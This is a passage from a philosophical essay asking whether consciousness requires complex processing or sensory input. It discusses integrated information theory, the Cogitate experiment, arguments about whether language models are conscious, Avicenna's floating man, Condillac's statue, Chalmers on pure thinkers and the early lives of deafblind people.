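Aaronson included the duplicated units to give Φ a definite value. If all the rows of weights differ, every division ties for weakest after the correction, but the uncorrected totals differ, so the definition gives no single value for Φ. Duplicating the rows reduces the mixing of information, yet produces a definite, high Φ. He takes this as a sign that the measure is fragile.

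Aaronson argues that a circuit doesn't have to connect each unit to billions of others, which might be impossible in practice. In an expander graph, a type of network, any group of gates on one side connects to a larger group on the other, even if each gate has only about three wires. A calculation that runs only forward should have a Φ of zero, so he proposes feeding the results back in as the next inputs and repeating the calculation.

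### Tononi accepts the conclusion

In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson describes a 14-page reply in which Tononi agreed that a large enough network of this kind would be conscious. Tononi added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates (each on if exactly one input is on) would be enough. Cutting a square grid of n gates in half severs about √n wires, so Φ grows roughly as √n. Cutting a single row of gates in half severs only one link, so its Φ stays tiny however long the row is.

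In defence of the conscious grid, Tononi pointed out that common sense once held that the Sun circles the Earth. He argued that we should judge a theory by how well it explains established facts, such as that people lose consciousness in dreamless sleep but not when they lose the cerebellum. Aaronson replied that a few clear cases fix what we mean by a word. If a new definition of temperature made boiling water colder than ice, we would conclude that it defined something else. He also noted that Tononi treats it as an established fact that the cerebellum is unconscious. Aaronson argued that if we can't assume a grid of gates is unconscious because that seems obvious, we can't assume it about the cerebellum either, and then the theory's account of the cerebellum is not evidence for the theory.

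Tononi also appealed to experience. A person looking at a blank wall is aware of many locations and the distances between them, and he argued that a grid has causal relationships with the same structure. Aaronson answered that a person looking at a rope also sees structure, with some points to the left of others, yet according to the theory a row of gates has no experience. Also, the fact that a person has an experience when seeing a wall does not show that the wall has one.

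Aaronson has the stronger argument about the cerebellum, but he has not proved that the grid is unconscious. Pautz (2018) finds the theory simple and elegant but lists Aaronson's cases among its problems. Either man's view casts doubt on Premise 1. If the grid is unconscious, a high Φ is not sufficient for consciousness. If Tononi is right, a grid that calculates nothing of interest could be conscious while a computer running a detailed simulation of a brain is not, so complex processing in the ordinary sense is not what makes a system conscious. Aaronson allows that a high Φ might still be necessary, in which case the child's brain would need one for the child to be conscious.

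### The right organisation in unlikely parts

A defender of complexity could say that the problem with the grid is that it doesn't do anything. A brain perceives, remembers and decides, and perhaps any system organised to do the same would be conscious. This is a form of functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of.

The philosopher Ned Block attacked functionalism in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He imagined giving each of the billion or so people in China a simple set of instructions and a two-way radio linking them to the others and to an artificial body without a brain. For an hour, each person does the job of one small element in a human mind, so the network has the same organisation as that mind. If functionalism is true, the network itself feels pain when something injures the body, apart from anything its members feel.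 Block thought this very doubtful.

Functionalists can reply that someone small enough to walk around inside a brain would see only cells exchanging chemicals, and the brain would seem no more likely to be conscious than the nation does. Our doubts about the nation may come from its slowness and strangeness. Others would deny consciousness to any system whose parts are themselves conscious. Integrated information theory's rule about overlapping systems excludes the nation because each citizen's brain is far more integrated. Block also offered a thought experiment against such exclusions, in which tiny aliens build spacecraft that behave exactly like elementary particles, and these gradually replace the matter in your body as you eat and breathe. You would go on talking and acting as before, and it would be strange if you lost consciousness merely because the spacecraft contain conscious aliens.

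John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that organisation is not enough. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with others. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand the symbols. Searle concluded that running a program, however good, does not produce understanding. Critics replied that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

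In another of Searle's examples, which is closer to a brain, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, where every junction corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes reproduce the pattern of firing, but Searle found no understanding in the man or in the pipes. He inferred that brains have causal powers that such a pattern leaves out. He did not identify these powers, and a functionalist can insist that the pipes do understand, or that memorising the rules creates a second mind in the man's head to which he has no access. The argument is also about understanding rather than feeling. This distinction matters for a child who has no language, because a being might feel something while understanding nothing.

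The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum defend the functionalist side with a formal model, the Conscious Turing Machine, which develops the global workspace idea. Many processors compete to place a piece of information in a single slot, and the machine broadcasts the winner to all of them. Some processors maintain a model of the world that includes the machine itself. The Blums hold that a suitable machine of this kind would be conscious whatever it was made of, and in *AI Consciousness Is Inevitable* (2024) they conclude that conscious machines will come. But they define conscious attention as all the processors receiving the broadcast, so the machine has conscious attention in their sense by definition. They still need a further argument that there is something it is like to be the machine.

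### Does life matter?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that what a system is made of may matter for consciousness because living things have to keep themselves alive. In his view, the brain's most basic task is to regulate the body, which it does by predicting variables like temperature and blood chemistry. He thinks the feeling of being an embodied self arises from these predictions. He also doubts that what a brain does can be separated from what it is made of, the way a program can be separated from the computer that runs it. A simulated brain may lack experience, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, lists Seth, Block and Searle among the prominent theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all.

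Schleisman and Levin lean toward the same view. They know of nobody who has lived to adulthood without a brainstem, and they connect this with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that basic awareness depends on the brainstem's maps of the body. But the absence of such adults is weak evidence that consciousness depends on the brainstem. The brainstem controls breathing, so people without one would die even if consciousness didn't require it.

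Functionalists often reply with a thought experiment that Chalmers developed, in which chips that send the same signals replace the neurons in a person's brain one by one, until no neurons remain. The person behaves normally throughout and says that nothing has changed. If their experience faded along the way, they would be badly wrong about it while reasoning perfectly well, which Chalmers finds implausible. Seth questions whether such chips are possible. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear the waste that their own metabolism produces, so a perfect replacement might need a metabolism too.

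A functionalist who answers that clearing waste has nothing to do with experience is assuming that only the signals matter, which Seth disputes. Seth's positive case has the same weakness as premise 1, because every clear case of consciousness involves both life and complexity. His view shows that somebody can accept everything we know about conscious brains and still reject premise 1. It also gives no reason to doubt that the child is conscious, because the child is alive and has a body to regulate in all three cases.

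### The Cogitate experiment

Laboratory experiments might do better than thought experiments, which can end in a clash of intuitions. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test of the two theories so far. The Cogitate collaboration brought supporters of both theories together with neutral researchers. They agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and only the neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

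The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for particular targets, so only some kinds of picture were relevant to their task. The researchers used functional MRI to measure blood flow in the brains of 120 people, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102 others, and recorded from electrodes inside the heads of 34 patients. They developed their analysis on a third of the data and tested it on the rest.

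| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what the person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Both areas revealed the kind of picture, but the prefrontal cortex mostly did not reveal which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Short prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it disappears | Lasting activity at the back, but in general no prefrontal burst at the end |
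| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | Prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for kinds of object | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between frontal and early visual areas |

In the electrode recordings, a computer could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, for about as long as the picture was shown. With prefrontal activity, it reached about 70% accuracy, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

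The serious failure for integrated information theory is the missing synchrony, because the theory ties consciousness to how areas of the network interact. The main failures for global workspace theory are the missing burst of activity when the picture disappeared and the missing information about orientation. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* adds that poor sensitivity does not explain the missing burst, since the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when a picture appeared and other areas responded when it disappeared. Supporters of global workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data, and the consortium declined to declare a winner.

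Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of either theory could revise their claims about which brain areas are involved and keep the mathematical core. The results are also limited evidence about premise 1, because every participant was a conscious human and every picture was easy to see. The experiment therefore tested how a conscious brain handles what it sees, not what makes a system conscious. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test planned in monkeys and mice.

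### Is integrated information theory pseudoscience?

The Cogitate experiment set off an unusually bitter dispute well before its final publication. In September 2023, more than 100 academics signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that the critics objected to the theory's wider implications, such as that plants might be slightly conscious, and argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. They said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng et al., 2025) sets out the objections in more detail.

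Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, reply that the theory starts from experience, accounts for it in testable terms, and has decades of mathematical and empirical work behind it. They see the accusation as a sign of crisis among researchers who assume consciousness is a matter of computation. Other scientists objected to the letter without adopting the theory. One was the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who took his doctorate with Tononi and has published criticism of the theory. His *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* goes through the letter point by point. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, examine the charge critically and consider what the field could learn from the clash.

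The word "pseudoscience" seems too strong for a theory whose supporters agreed in advance to a test that one of their main predictions then failed. But the critics are right that this prediction was about the brain, and that the experiment did not test the central claim, that consciousness is integrated information wherever it occurs. Some researchers think no experiment based on what people say or do could test that claim.

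### Same behaviour, different Φ

Adrien Doerig and colleagues gave the reason in 2019 with the unfolding argument. A lamp with one on-off button illustrates it. A circuit with a loop can control the lamp with a single unit, which combines its own last state with the present state of the button. A circuit without a loop can switch the lamp at exactly the same times for a fixed number of steps, if it has a separate input for the button's state at each step and combines these inputs in one forward pass.

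Hoel (2025) explains in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that, by a mathematical theorem, a network without loops can reproduce the outputs of any network with loops for the same inputs, although it usually needs many more units. The original may have a high Φ, while the replacement has a Φ of zero. Integrated information theory therefore implies that the original could be conscious and the replacement could not, even if both give the same answer to every question about what they experience. If scientists infer experience from such answers, the theory must be wrong about at least one of the networks. If its supporters reject the loop-free network's answers because its Φ is zero, they are assuming the theory they need to prove.

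A supporter of the theory can say that nobody tests theories by swapping brains for artificial networks, and that we should first test whether consciousness varies with Φ in healthy adults, whose reports we trust, before applying the theory to unfamiliar systems. This is reasonable, but even if consciousness does vary with Φ in these adults, something else that varies with Φ in human brains could be responsible for the experience.

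Hoel and Johannes Kleiner turned the problem into a dilemma for theories of consciousness in general. Scientists test a theory by comparing the experience it predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience they infer from the system's reports and behaviour. If the predictions and inferences are completely independent, somebody can substitute a system that behaves identically but works differently. The inferences then stay the same while the predictions change, so the theory fails. This objection also applies to recurrent processing theory. If predictions and inferences depend strictly on the same thing, as in the theory that whatever acts conscious is conscious, they can never disagree, and nobody can test the theory.

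The main published reply is that this dilemma must be too strong, since it would make a science of consciousness impossible. Hoel now thinks theories that require continual learning escape it. A fixed network without loops cannot stand in for a brain whose connections keep changing as it learns. This might protect the claim that the child is conscious, because its brain can keep learning from whatever signals reach it. But the child can report very little to compare with a theory's predictions, so scientists would have to test the theory on other people first.

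### Language models as a test case

Large language models allow a test of premise 1 that earlier philosophers could only imagine. These models have billions of adjustable connection strengths and can discuss experience fluently. A typical model produces text by passing the text so far through many layers in one direction, choosing the next piece of a word, adding it to the text and starting again. If complex enough processing by enough connected parts always produced experience, such a model would be an obvious candidate for consciousness.

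Theories of consciousness differ on whether a language model could be conscious. According to integrated information theory, a conventional computer has next to no experience, whatever program it runs. Recurrent processing theory looks to two-way exchange inside the network, but each pass through a language model runs only forward, although the model's output is then fed back in as input. Under global workspace theory, the answer depends on whether the model has a workspace. Seth would point out that the model has no life to maintain.

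*The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (2023), by Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and James Shine, was an early and influential comparison of language models with the brain. They argued that the models lacked an animal's rich sensory contact with the world, lacked features of the thalamocortical system that neuroscientists link to consciousness, and were not living organisms whose survival depended on what they did. Their point about input is weaker now, since many newer models take in images and sound as well as text. The difference in architecture remains, but it counts against consciousness only if a conscious system must work as mammals do, and nobody has yet shown which features of the thalamocortical system are indispensable.

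In July 2026 Gurnee and others reported a workspace-like structure in a language model, which makes it harder to claim that such models lack anything like the organisation that global workspace theory requires. The finding would be evidence of consciousness only if the theory is correct, and the Cogitate results leave that in doubt. Even if the theory is correct, a structure could share information widely without the sudden, self-sustaining activity that Dehaene and Changeux consider essential in the brain.

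Hoel argues that we can rule out consciousness in present language models without choosing a theory of consciousness. For any such model, there is a system with the same inputs and outputs that no serious theory could count as conscious, such as a huge table that lists a reply to every possible prompt. A theory that counts the model as conscious but not the table fails the substitution test, because their behaviour is the same. A theory that counts both as conscious because of their behaviour is untestable. Hoel concludes that no testable theory could count the model as conscious, and therefore that it is not conscious. The argument does not apply to a human brain because the brain keeps learning, whereas the model's connection strengths stay fixed while people use it.

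The last step of his argument is the weakest. If no testable theory could count language models as conscious, science could never establish that they are. They might still be conscious, though, unless every fact about consciousness must be testable in this way.

Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody can settle the question yet, and that people will have built thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone can. He takes the disagreement among leading experts as evidence that neither answer is obvious. Dehaene and two collaborators argued in 2017 that a few changes could make self-driving cars conscious, and in a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years.

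His deeper argument concerns ten features that may be essential to consciousness. They include unity (all of a subject's experiences at one time belong together), access (experiences are available for reasoning, memory and report) and luminosity (anyone who has an experience is in some way aware of having it). If access is essential, experience can never occur in a part of the brain that affects nothing else. If luminosity is essential, every conscious being must represent its own states, perhaps including a newborn child. Schwitzgebel argues that neither introspection nor analysis of the concept can tell us which of the ten are essential, and that the same doubt applies to theories of consciousness when people apply them to AI. Introspection reveals at most what human experience is like, and a feature that our experience always has may not be essential to consciousness. Anyone who asserts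 premise 1 would have to know which features are essential and that enough complexity guarantees all of them.

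## Can there be thought or experience without any senses?

Sensory input might also be essential to consciousness, and philosophers argued about this for centuries before anyone could measure a brain. Most of them asked whether a mind without senses could think, which is a different question from whether it could feel anything, so we need to be careful when applying their answers to the child.

### Avicenna's floating man

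The Persian philosopher and physician Avicenna (Ibn Sina) described the best-known case in the eleventh century. He asks the reader to imagine being a man whom God has created all at once and fully formed. The man cannot see. He floats in air or a void, feeling no breeze, with his limbs spread so that none touches another. Alwishah (2013), in *Ibn Sīnā on Floating Man Arguments*, translates a later version in which the man also hears no sound.

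Avicenna is sure that this man would affirm that he exists. The man would not affirm that he has limbs, a heart or a brain, or that anything exists outside him. If he somehow imagined a hand, he would not take it to be part of himself.

Many readers compare this with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, argue that the argument has a narrower, metaphysical purpose. Aristotle had defined the soul by its relation to the body, and Avicenna wanted to know whether that relation belongs to the soul's essence. His test was whether someone can grasp what a thing is without grasping that it has the feature in question. We can understand what a triangle is without thinking of three equal sides, so equal sides are not essential to triangles. The argument then runs as follows:

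1. A feature is essential to the soul only if nobody can grasp the soul without grasping that feature.
2. The floating man grasps his own soul without grasping any connection to a body.
3. Therefore a connection to a body is not essential to the soul.

On this reading, the man's self-awareness is a premise. Avicenna expects an insightful reader to accept it and does not try to prove it.

The usual objection is that we can know a thing in one way and fail to recognise it in another. Almotahari, in *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation*, gives the example of a woman who believes that Lady Gaga is a celebrity and that her neighbour Stefani Germanotta is not, although they are the same person. The floating man might likewise be his body without knowing it. Adamson and Benevich answer that, in Avicenna's theory of knowledge, someone who has fully grasped an essence can tell what belongs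 to it. This keeps the argument valid but makes premise 2 harder to accept, because the man now has to grasp the essence of his soul, not merely notice that he exists. They also point out that the argument leaves open whether souls always come with bodies, since something can be true of every member of a kind without being part of its essence. For example, the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, although this is not part of what defines a triangle. So even if Avicenna is right about the soul's essence, human thought might always need a working brain.

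The psychological reading concerns self-awareness. According to Alwishah, Avicenna held that to be a self is to be aware of oneself, directly and without interruption, even when asleep or drunk. He thought that people who wake from dreamless sleep with nothing to report have only forgotten that they were aware. His student Bahmanyār objected that self-awareness might be one more impression, and Avicenna replied that nobody can be aware of having an impression without being aware of the self that has it. Hume later wrote that he could never catch himself without a perception. Avicenna's reply may be true of someone who thinks "I am having this impression", but a creature with no notion of itself could presumably still feel pain.

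If Avicenna is right, the child is aware of itself in all three cases, because every self is aware of itself. But this follows from his theory of the self, and the floating man does not prove it. It is also unclear whether such awareness would be an experience. The historian of philosophy Therese Scarpelli Cory finds that, by the middle of the thirteenth century, Latin thinkers widely assumed that the soul constantly knows itself, but not consciously. Self-knowledge of that kind would not make the child conscious.

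The floating man also differs from the child in that he is an adult with a fully formed mind and can still sense. Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, observes that the man's vision is only shrouded and that his limbs would feel each other if they met. He might also feel his posture and heartbeat, or form mental images. He is therefore closest to the child in Case B, who has only bodily feeling.

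Avicenna's man does resemble a newborn in one respect, because he has no earlier knowledge and so cannot rely on memories. Almotahari compares Avicenna's thought experiment with a modern version by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose subject does have memories. Anscombe imagined herself floating in a tank of tepid water, unable to see or speak and with her whole body numb, and still telling herself that she would not let this happen again. Her example shows at most that an adult who already has language and memories can go on thinking when sensation stops. Avicenna wanted a thinker with no past, and he could get one only by having God create the mind ready-made, whereas a child's mind has to develop.

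### Condillac's statue

In his *Treatise on the Sensations* (1754), the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac imagined a marble statue with the inner organisation of a human being and a mind that has never had an idea. The marble keeps out all sensation until Condillac opens the senses one at a time, beginning with smell. When someone holds a rose to its nose, the statue is, from its own point of view, the smell of a rose. It has no idea of a rose, a nose or an outside world.

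Condillac then tries to derive the rest of the mind from smells. The statue is paying attention when one smell fills its whole capacity to feel. If the smell lingers after the rose has gone, the statue has a memory. A different smell allows it to compare the two, and because some smells are pleasant and others are not, it begins to want the pleasant ones back. Condillac concludes that a single sense is enough to produce all the basic faculties of the mind. Hearing, taste and sight enrich the statue's experience, but only touch teaches it that anything else exists. It feels the contact in both places when its hand meets its own chest, but only in the hand when it touches another object.

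Before the rose arrives, the statue is like the child in Case C and has no experience. Condillac stipulates that its mind has no ideas, so he does not argue for this. In a less famous passage, which is closer to Case B, the statue has the sense of touch but nothing touches it. It feels only the parts of its body acting on each other, above all as it breathes. Condillac calls this lowest degree of feeling the "fundamental feeling", so he would say that the child in Case B is conscious.

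Condillac's statue shows that a person can trace all thought to the senses and still hold that thought requires very little sensory input. It is not evidence about real infants, because Condillac gave the statue a finished body and decided what each sensation would do to it.

### What the senses supply to thought

Condillac belonged to the empiricist tradition. Chalmers traces one of its central ideas from Aristotle through Aquinas. Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, and Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses. Hume claimed that all our simple ideas first come from simple impressions, and concluded that a blind man can form no notion of colours, nor a deaf man of sounds. By his reasoning, the child in Case A would have no idea of colour or sound but could have ideas of warmth, sweetness or pain.

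Hume's claim is about where thoughts get their materials. It does not imply that experience depends on thought, because a child's first impression would already be an experience, before the child had any ideas.

Rationalists have denied that all thought needs such materials. Plato held that we can think about the forms, the eternal patterns of things, before we have bodies, and Descartes held that the pure intellect works independently of the senses. Immanuel Kant took a middle position. He thought the mind itself supplies concepts such as cause and substance, but the senses have to supply something for these concepts to apply to, which is why he said that thoughts without content are empty. On a simple reading of Kant, the child in Case C might be born with the capacity to think about causes but never have an object to think about.

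### Chalmers's case for pure thinkers

Chalmers argued for a limited form of the rationalist view in an address to the American Philosophical Association in January 2023. He argued against what he calls the *sense-thought thesis*, the claim that anything that thinks must be able to sense or have been able to earlier. By thinking he mainly means judging that something is the case, which requires concepts.

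He defines sensing very broadly. Input from the outside world is enough, and so is sensory experience or an image-like form of representation. The bodily senses count as well, but introspection does not. This breadth makes the thesis easier to defend, so only a pure thinker, which lacks even mental images, can be a counterexample. The argument has three premises:

1. At first sight, we can conceive of a pure thinker.
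2. If we can conceive of something at first sight, it is possible unless there is a defeater, meaning a fact that undermines either the conceiving or the step from conceivable to possible.
3. There is no such defeater.
4. Therefore pure thinkers are possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

To make premise 1 easier to accept, Chalmers suggests a system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and eventually proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

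Chalmers spends most of his argument looking for reasons why a pure thinker, a being that thinks without any senses, might be impossible. Researchers could discover that thinking has a hidden nature that involves sensing, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. A supposed pure thinker would then only be doing something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that anything that meets the conceptual requirements for thinking is thinking, however strange its inner workings. He adds that even if he is wrong about this, schminking would be just as good as thinking in many ways.

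He then considers five theories that might connect all thought to the senses, the body or the environment. Each has a weak version that applies to some thoughts and a strong version that applies to all thoughts. Only the strong version would rule out pure thinkers.

| Theory | Strong version | Chalmers's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Sensory experience or representation is part of every concept | This is plausible for "red" but not for "two". The evidence favours non-sensory representations in mathematics, and findings about humans would not rule out other kinds of thinker |
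| Externalism | Every thought depends partly on the thinker's relations to its environment | Thinking about water may require some contact with water, but a thinker who does not rely on other people's use of words could apparently think that two plus two is four without any |
| Extended mind | All thinking involves active connections to tools in the environment | The standard argument compares the use of tools with thinking inside the head, so it assumes that some thinking happens there |
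| Embodied mind | All thinking involves processes in the body | Recent reviews find the weak version much more plausible |
| Enactive mind | All thinking involves bodily action | Arithmetic may require mental action, but it is much less plausible that it requires the ability to move |

These replies are reasonable, but they show only that nobody has established a strong version. Chalmers himself calls them far from conclusive. Premise 3 needs more than the absence of known defeaters, because something can seem conceivable only until we learn more. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, mathematicians could apparently conceive of a counterexample, even though none was possible.

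A sceptic can also ask why the system's inner states are about numbers if nothing has ever connected them to anything. Chalmers answers that concepts in logic and mathematics get their content largely from the role they play in the thinker's reasoning. This is more convincing for concepts like "and" or "plus" than it would be for "rose".

The most important part of Chalmers's address for the child's case is his concession that a human who lacked every sense from birth, including the bodily ones, would very likely never develop the ability to think, given ordinary biology and present medical technology. He knows of no such person, and he does not count Helen Keller as a pure thinker because she kept several senses. He suggests that new technology might one day allow a human to develop some thought without any senses, though it would probably be cruel to try.

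Chalmers's conclusion is about what kinds of thinker could exist, and he does not claim that the child in Case C would become one. An artificial system might start out with the structures that thinking requires, but a human infant has to build many of them and may need the senses to do so, even if the senses are not part of thinking itself.

### What a pure thinker could think

Chalmers expects a pure thinker to have a wide range of thoughts. It could think that it exists and that it is thinking. It could use logical concepts such as "and" and "therefore", and general concepts such as object, property, cause, chance and truth. It could use these to form hypotheses about the outside world, for example that another thinker exists, or that something is causing its own thoughts. If it could introspect, it might notice patterns in its thinking and develop a small science to explain them.

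A pure thinker could not fully grasp what red, loud or painful means. It would be like Mary, the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It would also have at most a theoretical understanding of walking or dancing. It could describe space mathematically but might not grasp space as we perceive it. It could not pick out something around it as "this" or "that", and it could think of water only by a description, because it has never had any connection with it. Chalmers says that pure thinkers would know reality outside the mind largely by its structure.

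A life of pure thought sounds bleak. Chalmers quotes the philosopher Catherine Wilson, who wrote that if Descartes was right about immortal souls, people after death would be "almost nothing", with no pain, pleasure or memory of past events. Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun, but he thinks there would be more to it than Wilson describes.

Many researchers have argued that language models cannot think or understand because their words are not connected to the world through perception. Chalmers concludes that if pure thinkers are possible, a lack of senses alone does not rule out thought. Unlike a pure thinker, a language model also receives text, which counts as sensory input under his broad definition. He compares such a model to a being that thinks and talks but has no sense beyond language. This being could think about Barack Obama after reading about him,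 much as we think about people we have never met, though it would still not fully grasp red. Chalmers leaves open whether language models actually think, because there are other arguments that they do not.

### Feeling without thinking

A newborn might feel hunger or cold without judging anything to be true, so Chalmers's concession does not imply that the child is unconscious in any of the three cases.

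Thought might also occur without experience. Chalmers believes that a pure thinker would be conscious, because there is something it is like to reason. But he notes that even if all conscious experience were sensory, pure thinkers would still be possible if a being could think without being conscious. So his argument does not show that experience can occur without senses.

Suppose that the brain of the child in Case C produces something like a dream, with vague colours or sounds. The child would then be conscious and have sensory experience without working sense organs. Since Chalmers counts sensory experience of any kind as sensing, the child would not be a pure thinker.

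### Does thinking have a feeling of its own?

Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, argues more directly that experience doesn't need sensory processing. Cognitive phenomenology is what it is like to think, apart from any accompanying pictures or inner speech. Someone might think that buses are yellow while picturing a bus, and later think the same thing in words. Supporters of cognitive phenomenology say the two experiences share something that is neither picture nor sound.

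In another common example, two people hear the same English sentence, but only one of them knows English. Their experiences seem to differ even though the sounds are the same. As the philosopher Joseph Levine pointed out, this doesn't show that thinking can be an experience by itself, because understanding may only change how the listener experiences the sounds. Turner needs the stronger claim that the experience of thinking can occur without any sensory experience. He defends it in two ways, without committing to the assumptions behind either.

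One argument for experience without senses starts from the contentless awareness that some meditators report, in which even the sense of being a self disappears. The philosopher Steven Katz doubts that such a state is possible, because he thinks concepts shape all experience, including a mystic's. Others could accept the reports but deny that an empty state counts as thinking. Turner answers that it might be a thought about nothingness, and adds that some people in meditation or in a sensory deprivation tank may be aware of thoughts and nothing else. For the child, it hardly matters whether the empty state counts as thinking, because experience can occur without sensory content if there is something it is like to be in that state.

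Turner's other route relies on the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order theory. According to Rosenthal, a suitable thought that one is in a certain state is enough for experience, even if the state doesn't exist. Someone could then have the experience of seeing a red bus without being in any visual state. On this theory, experience doesn't require senses, but it does require thoughts about one's own mental states. If Chalmers is right that a human without any senses would never learn to think, Rosenthal's theory implies that the child in Case C is not conscious.

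Turner still has to show that if experience can occur without sensory *experience*, it can also occur without sensory *processing* in the brain. He thinks this is the best explanation of such cases. But a meditator's ears and skin keep sending signals, and the brain may process these without the meditator noticing. The meditator has also had many years of seeing, hearing and touching. Turner recognises that consciousness may need sensory processing to develop, and that a person may only later be able to have thoughts without sensory experience. He replies that nobody has explained how both could be true.

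According to Tononi, the cortex needs the senses while it develops but can work without them afterwards, much as a stone arch needs a wooden frame only while masons are building it. Even if we take the reports from meditation at face value, they come from people whose brains have already developed, so they are very weak evidence about a child who has never sensed anything.

### The enactivist reply

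Enactivists hold that experience is something an organism does, rather than something that happens inside a brain. In the sensorimotor version, to be conscious is to have the abilities to sense and move that let an organism explore its surroundings. In the autopoietic version, a conscious being must also be alive, meaning that it continually produces and maintains itself while interacting with its environment.

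Turner considers whether an enactivist could say that consciousness needs a living body but not sensory processing. He thinks not, because self-maintenance arguably depends on sensing and acting. But if he is right, enactivists have a reason to reject his earlier conclusion that experience does not need sensory processing. He assumes this disputed conclusion when he answers them.

On the sensorimotor view, the child in Case B could be conscious because it can move a limb and feel it move, although some enactivists may require contact with the outside world. The child in Case C could not be conscious on this view, because nothing it did would change what it felt. Most supporters of the autopoietic version would agree, since they also require sensing and acting. Seth's biological view does not require the child to explore anything.

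Dreams are an obvious difficulty for enactivists, because a sleeper interacts very little with the surroundings. Enactivists can fairly reply that dreamers use skills they acquired while awake, but this means that ordinary dreams cannot decide the question. Deciding it would require someone who had never sensed anything, and that person would have no way to tell us about their dreams.

### A baby whose brain tests as normal

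A popular version of the thought experiment, Wait But Why's *What would it be like to be a person with no senses?*, imagines a baby born unable to see, hear, feel, smell or taste, whose parents keep it alive in the hope of a cure. A drip feeds it, tubes remove its waste, and machines move its limbs to keep its blood flowing. The cure never comes, and the person dies of natural causes at 80. Repeated tests throughout the person's life show "a normally functioning conscious brain". The reader has to say what it would be like to be this person.

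That stipulation already includes the word "conscious", which settles the question the child is supposed to test. If the tests are right, there is something it is like to be this person, and we can only ask what it is like. This person has never had anything to remember and has never learned a word, though many readers will probably imagine themselves in the dark with their own thoughts and memories.

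The word "normally" is also a problem, because a normal brain responds to voices and touch, and this one cannot. The author could mean that the brain looks normal in other ways, such as how it sleeps and wakes. But whether a brain would develop even that far after a lifetime without input is a factual question, and the author assumes that it would. Avicenna made a similar assumption when he had God create a complete man.

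It is also unclear which senses the person lacks. Wait But Why lists the five familiar senses and adds that the person cannot perceive anything done to them. Read strictly, "never feels anything" also rules out feeling pain, breath and heartbeat, which is Case C. If it refers only to touch, the person may still feel an aching stomach or a racing heart, as in Case B, and may even feel the machines bending an arm. People who answer "like nothing at all" and those who answer "like a dim awareness of one's body" may therefore be imagining different cases.

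A better version would leave out the word "conscious" and state only what the tests measured. The reader would then have to decide whether those measurements are good evidence of experience. Researchers have checked such tests mainly against people's reports of their own experience, which this person has never been able to give.

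## What have deafblind people shown and reported?

Some deafblind people, who have severe loss of both sight and hearing, are in Case A or close to it and have learned a language, then described their lives before they had one. Their testimony is the most direct evidence we have about the imagined child, but what we can conclude from each account depends on when the person lost each sense. Someone who saw and heard for a year or two may have kept something from that time without remembering it.

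Most deafblind people could see or hear at first. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) notes in its history that few were born deafblind. Scarlet fever or meningitis sometimes took both senses at once in childhood, and in later years people more often became deaf first and blind afterwards. Of the three best-known cases, only Marie Heurtin may never have seen or heard anything.

| | Lost sight and hearing | Sight and hearing before that | Age when teaching through touch began |
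|---|---|---|---|
| Laura Bridgman (1829–1889) | At two, from scarlet fever | About two years | Seven |
| Helen Keller (1880–1968) | At 19 months, from an illness | 19 months, with a few spoken words | Six |
| Marie Heurtin (1885–1921) | Reportedly at birth | Reportedly none | Nine, almost ten |

### Teaching language through the hand

Scarlet fever also destroyed nearly all of Bridgman's sense of smell and much of her taste, so she depended on touch even more than most deafblind people do. At home in New Hampshire she followed her mother around, felt what her mother's hands were doing and copied it, and she learned to knit this way. Her family pushed her to mean "go" and pulled her to mean "come". A pat on the head meant approval, and a pat on the back meant disapproval.

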